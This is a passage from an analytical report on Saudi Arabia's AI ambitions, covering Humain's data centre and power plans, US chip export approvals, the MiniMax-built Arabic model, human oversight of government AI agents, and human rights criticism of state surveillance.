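| Al-Saad centre, Riyadh | 100 megawatts, with an option to expand to 200 | Out to tender in October |
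| Large campus | 6 gigawatts | Infrastructure contractor chosen by September |
| Humain's overall target | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, over 6 by 2034 | Announced |

The 2030 target is possible. Saudi capacity grew about sevenfold in roughly five years, and another sevenfold increase would bring it to about 3.2 gigawatts in the early 2030s. But that would mean adding nearly 3,000 megawatts, which is much harder than adding 400, and the country would need the chips, power lines and customers at about the same time.

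Humain has started with power infrastructure. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund in November 2026. According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a Nexithon Technologies company blog post, up to $293 million is for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations and connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much.

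Building the power supply before buying most of the chips makes sense if nobody knows how fast AI will improve. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, while a substation lasts for decades, and factories could use the power if demand for AI fell short. Money spent on power is therefore safer than money spent on chips if AI progress plateaus, and Humain can add chips sooner if progress speeds up.

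Some data centre capacity in Saudi Arabia is for foreign customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in the Nvidia expansion are for an unnamed American customer. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported that the foreign cloud company Nebius is the first customer at Humain's campus in Neom, the new development that includes Oxagon. Such customers help pay for the buildings, but if AGI made computing power scarce, the government might have to wait for their contracts to end before using the machines itself.

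War is another risk. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon had to move work to other regions. According to Hancock, Humain said its timetable was on track despite the war between the United States and Iran. But the strikes may make customers reluctant to keep essential systems in the Gulf.

### American chips and Chinese models

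Humain needs the US government's permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain's announced plans were far larger. It spoke of deploying up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, some perhaps in the United States, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. It also planned a Riyadh site with Amazon that would have up to 150,000 AI chips, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025).

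The 84-megawatt plan averages about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 35,000 GPUs would use about 110 megawatts, or 6% of Humain's target for 2030. Humain therefore needs many more approvals to reach its target, and a change in US policy could delay the whole programme. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the first approval as part of an American "Compute Diplomacy" strategy, which implies that the US government expects something in return.

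The United Arab Emirates has a better deal with Washington than Saudi Arabia does. The United States loosened its export controls on the Emirates in July 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Emirati company G42 can now buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement. Amin wants to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, although Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no definite timetable.

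In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules again, to stop Chinese companies and others from training advanced models on American chips in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that five more countries would need licences because of the risk of chips being diverted. Saudi Arabia was not among them, but it already needed permission. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers.

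Those checks could be awkward for Humain because its largest Arabic model is partly Chinese. Humain commissioned the model, humain-m3, from the Chinese company MiniMax and announced it in September 2026, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the deal as a sign that the kingdom was deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. The deal gives Saudi Arabia a second source of technology but may also make Washington more cautious about chip exports.

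The model has 428 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and MiniMax trained it on more than a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of native Arabic text. Middle East AI News, citing Humain, reported that the model had the highest average score among leading Arabic systems across seven test sets. At launch it was available only as a research preview, and Humain promised to release the weights after safety training.

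Saudi Arabia's home-grown alternative is ALLaM, a family of Arabic models that SDAIA began. A version with 34 billion parameters runs Humain Chat, which was at first available only inside the country. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* described it as the first version Humain had built itself, whereas *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* credits it to SDAIA and says Humain adopted it later. The evaluation found it strong in several tasks, including reasoning and Arabic dialects. That makes it a useful Arabic assistant, but the results are not evidence that Saudi researchers could train a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra.

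### Keeping people in charge

Human oversight became a prominent theme of Saudi AI policy in autumn 2026. On 14 September, SDAIA's president, Al-Ghamdi, warned that faster innovation could be dangerous if people let AI make important decisions without enough supervision. He told reporters in Riyadh that the aim was to preserve the human role, not to slow innovation, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. A month later, Hussain (2026) asked in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* how much authority machines should have as AI spreads through transport and logistics.

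Al-Ghamdi also noted that AI can make decisions with a speed and efficiency that people would struggle to match, which makes those decisions hard to supervise. If the housing agent decided 10,000 applications a day and an official needed three minutes to check each one, the ministry would need more than 60 full-time checkers. It could instead check a random 200, which would take one person about ten hours. This would soon reveal a common error, but if the agent made one disastrous decision that day, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including it.

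A ministry has to choose which decisions always need a person, and it should base that choice on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Officials could let an AI agent approve small payments and have people decide evictions. More capable AI makes human review harder to maintain, because staff stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right.

The government wants its own offices to use more AI. SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy would make AI the default consideration for public services and operations, with human oversight and data protection, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). The consultation closed on 28 July. If the policy takes effect before officials have learned to supervise AI, they could end up approving its decisions without reading them.

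### Outside criticism and the Saudi answer

Critics object first to the state's commercial interest. The African Mirror's *Saudi Arabia has big AI ambitions*, a reprint of a 2025 article from The Conversation, warned that the country's AI plans could harm human rights, and noted that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had launched Humain. He also chairs SDAIA, which writes AI policy, so he oversees the rules while backing the company with the most to gain from light ones. An official who wanted to stop a Humain product would be in a difficult position, though this doesn't prove that SDAIA favours Humain.

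The country's record on speech and surveillance makes the concern more serious. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Saudi Arabia released at least 44 prisoners who had been jailed for peaceful expression, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*. Many others remained in prison, and those released faced surveillance and travel bans. SMEX, a digital rights group, said the misuse of Pegasus spyware against activists contradicted the country's public statements on responsible AI.

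Other groups have applied this criticism to the AI deals. *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025), published by ADHRB, a campaign group that works on the Gulf, described the Saudi AI market as unregulated. The 2026 framework only partly addresses this, because it is voluntary. When the French company Mistral agreed to work with Humain on AI under Saudi control, the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 15* asked whether the partnership could strengthen surveillance and censorship, but offered no evidence that it had.

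A state that wants to read everyone's messages today is limited partly by how many people it can employ to interpret them, and AGI would largely remove that limit. The framework lists spying as a harmful use, but a security agency that considers its surveillance lawful might not count it as misuse.

Independent review would help here, but there is little sign of it. According to Gowling WLG, organisations rate their own systems and choose their own safeguards, and no outside body has to confirm the result. People who complain in public also take a risk. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*, UN officials acknowledged in February 2025 that the UN had cut a human rights defender's criticism from a recording of a panel in Riyadh after the Saudi government complained.

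Saudi officials have responded in general terms, without naming these groups. Abdulrahman Alhabib, SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, said that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it. He told Al-Eqtisadiah in *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that the country had developed more than 12 tools for governing AI. SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Alshahrani, said that the authority started work on ethical principles in 2021 and published them in 2022, Al-Eqtisadiah reported.

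Alhabib is partly right, since people choose to spy on critics and AI only makes it easier. But the critics are complaining about those people, and more tools won't address their complaint if the state uses all of them to check itself. SDAIA could respond more convincingly by publishing the risk assessments of a few government systems, with sensitive details removed, and letting outside researchers test the systems and report what they find.
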